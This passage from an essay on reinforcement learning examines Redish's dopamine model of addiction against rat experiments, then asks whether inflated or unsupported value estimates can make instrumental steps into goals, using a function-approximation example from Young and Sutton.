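Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, objected that cocaine may be the wrong drug for the test, since it slows the removal of dopamine and can inhibit the neurons that release it. But Keiflin and Janak (2015), in *Dopamine prediction errors in reward learning and addiction*, review evidence that cocaine increases dopamine bursts in awake rats, and that the surges continue after the rats have learned to expect the drug. This supports Redish's assumption about dopamine, but it also makes the blocking result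 harder to dismiss.

Jaffe and colleagues used nicotine instead. They measured how much rats preferred a lever that turned on the second cue, with 0.5 meaning no preference.

| Reward | Second cue without blocking | Second cue with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Nicotine | 0.55 | 0.57 |

The food results show blocking, but the nicotine results do not. However, the score of 0.55 was not reliably different from 0.5, so the nicotine rats may have learned too little for blocking to reduce. Seven rats that responded strongly to the first nicotine cue scored 0.74 on the second, as the model predicts, but the researchers selected this small group based on its earlier responses.

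Lehmann, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids*, recorded from dopamine neurons. Rats learned that one sound predicted sugar solution and another predicted remifentanil, a short-acting opioid. Runaway value should make the neurons respond more strongly to the drug's sound. In the 21 neurons recorded, responses to the two sounds did not differ, even though the rats worked harder for the drug than for the sugar. A small difference could go unnoticed in so few neurons, but the model predicts a large one. A second experiment with a different task gave the same result. Exposure to the opioid had instead strengthened the responses to cues in general.

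Experiments that stimulate dopamine neurons give mixed support. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* (2019) reports that such stimulation can overcome blocking and can keep a learned response from dying out. The second effect resembles an error signal sustaining a value after the reward has gone. But in *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons* (2024), stimulation at 20 pulses per second, close to the natural error signal, gave cues no value. At 50 pulses per second, it acted like a specific reward that the animals worked for. In that case, the stimulation is itself a reward, which an experimenter could remove.

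Together, the results make Redish's model doubtful as an account of addiction, but they don't affect its mathematical point that a learning rule whose error cannot fall to zero will increase the learned value without limit.

### Means that become ends

In the chain, A and B have only instrumental value, as steps towards the goal. Nothing in the stored numbers shows this, and a greedy policy uses only those numbers. It therefore acts the same way whether the reward is still there, has gone without the agent noticing, or never existed.

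This suggests that unsupported value is the extreme case of value whose source is forgotten. If a reward has just disappeared, the next few trips will correct the value it left behind, but if the agent never returns, the value lasts. If noise or shared parameters sustain the value, it survives even when the agent does return. In the example with estimates of 166 and 66, it eventually equals the value learned by an agent that never had a reward. At that point the original reward no longer affects what the agent does. This is an inference from the update rules, and none of the studies of inflated values tested it as an account of goals.

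The main objection is that a value estimate is a prediction, and a wrong prediction isn't a goal. An agent that values A at 0.9 is forecasting reward, and in the chain it drops that forecast after two trips. An agent that wanted to be in A for its own sake would keep going there after learning that no reward follows. An error that lasts a long time is still not a goal. And where unsupported value is the same for every action, as in the zero-reward environment, it doesn't affect behaviour.

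The objection is right about what a critic's estimates mean, but it overstates how well experience corrects them. In *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, Young and Sutton (2020) give an example in which an agent learns correctly about every state it visits and still ends up with the worst policy. The agent chooses between two paths, each with two states, and the approximator forces some states to share an estimate.

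| State | True value | Shares its estimate with |
|---|---|---|
| Left path, first state | 0 | Right path, second state |
| Left path, second state | −1 | Right path, first state |
| Right path, first state | 2 | Left path, second state |
| Right path, second state | 3 | Left path, first state |

An agent that goes right correctly learns values of 2 and 3 for the two states on that path. But the 3 also becomes the estimate for the first state on the left, so the agent switches to the left path. There it corrects that estimate to 0 and learns that the second state is worth −1. The −1 also becomes the estimate for the first state on the right, so the agent stays on the left, where it earns 0 instead of 2, even though it has corrected the inflated value that led it there. The algorithm learns from full returns, so bootstrapping doesn't cause this.

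Behaviour and value can separate further in an actor-critic method, because engineers can run the trained actor without the critic. The actor would then keep walking from A to the goal whether or not the reward was there. If training continued after the reward was removed, the errors would be negative while the critic's estimates fell, which would discourage the walk. Those errors would stop once the estimates reached zero, and any remaining habit could persist. This too is an inference from the update rules. A critic's estimate, high or low, is therefore poor evidence of what a trained policy pursues. The falling Atari scores of 2015 show that inflated values can damage behaviour, but we can't tell from a lower score what the agent was pursuing.

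Training on reward also does not establish that the policy pursues reward. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx describes theories as requiring reward in natural agents to be both a simple signal for updates and what the agent tries to achieve. The learning algorithms need only the signal. If the reward always comes from the same place, training equally favours a policy that seeks the reward and one that seeks the place.

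To tell these policies apart, an experimenter would have to move the reward and give the agent enough experience to learn its new location. Suppose the agent then kept choosing the old place over a larger reward elsewhere, even though its critic correctly predicted both returns. That would be much better evidence than any inflated value estimate that reaching the old place had changed from a means to an end.
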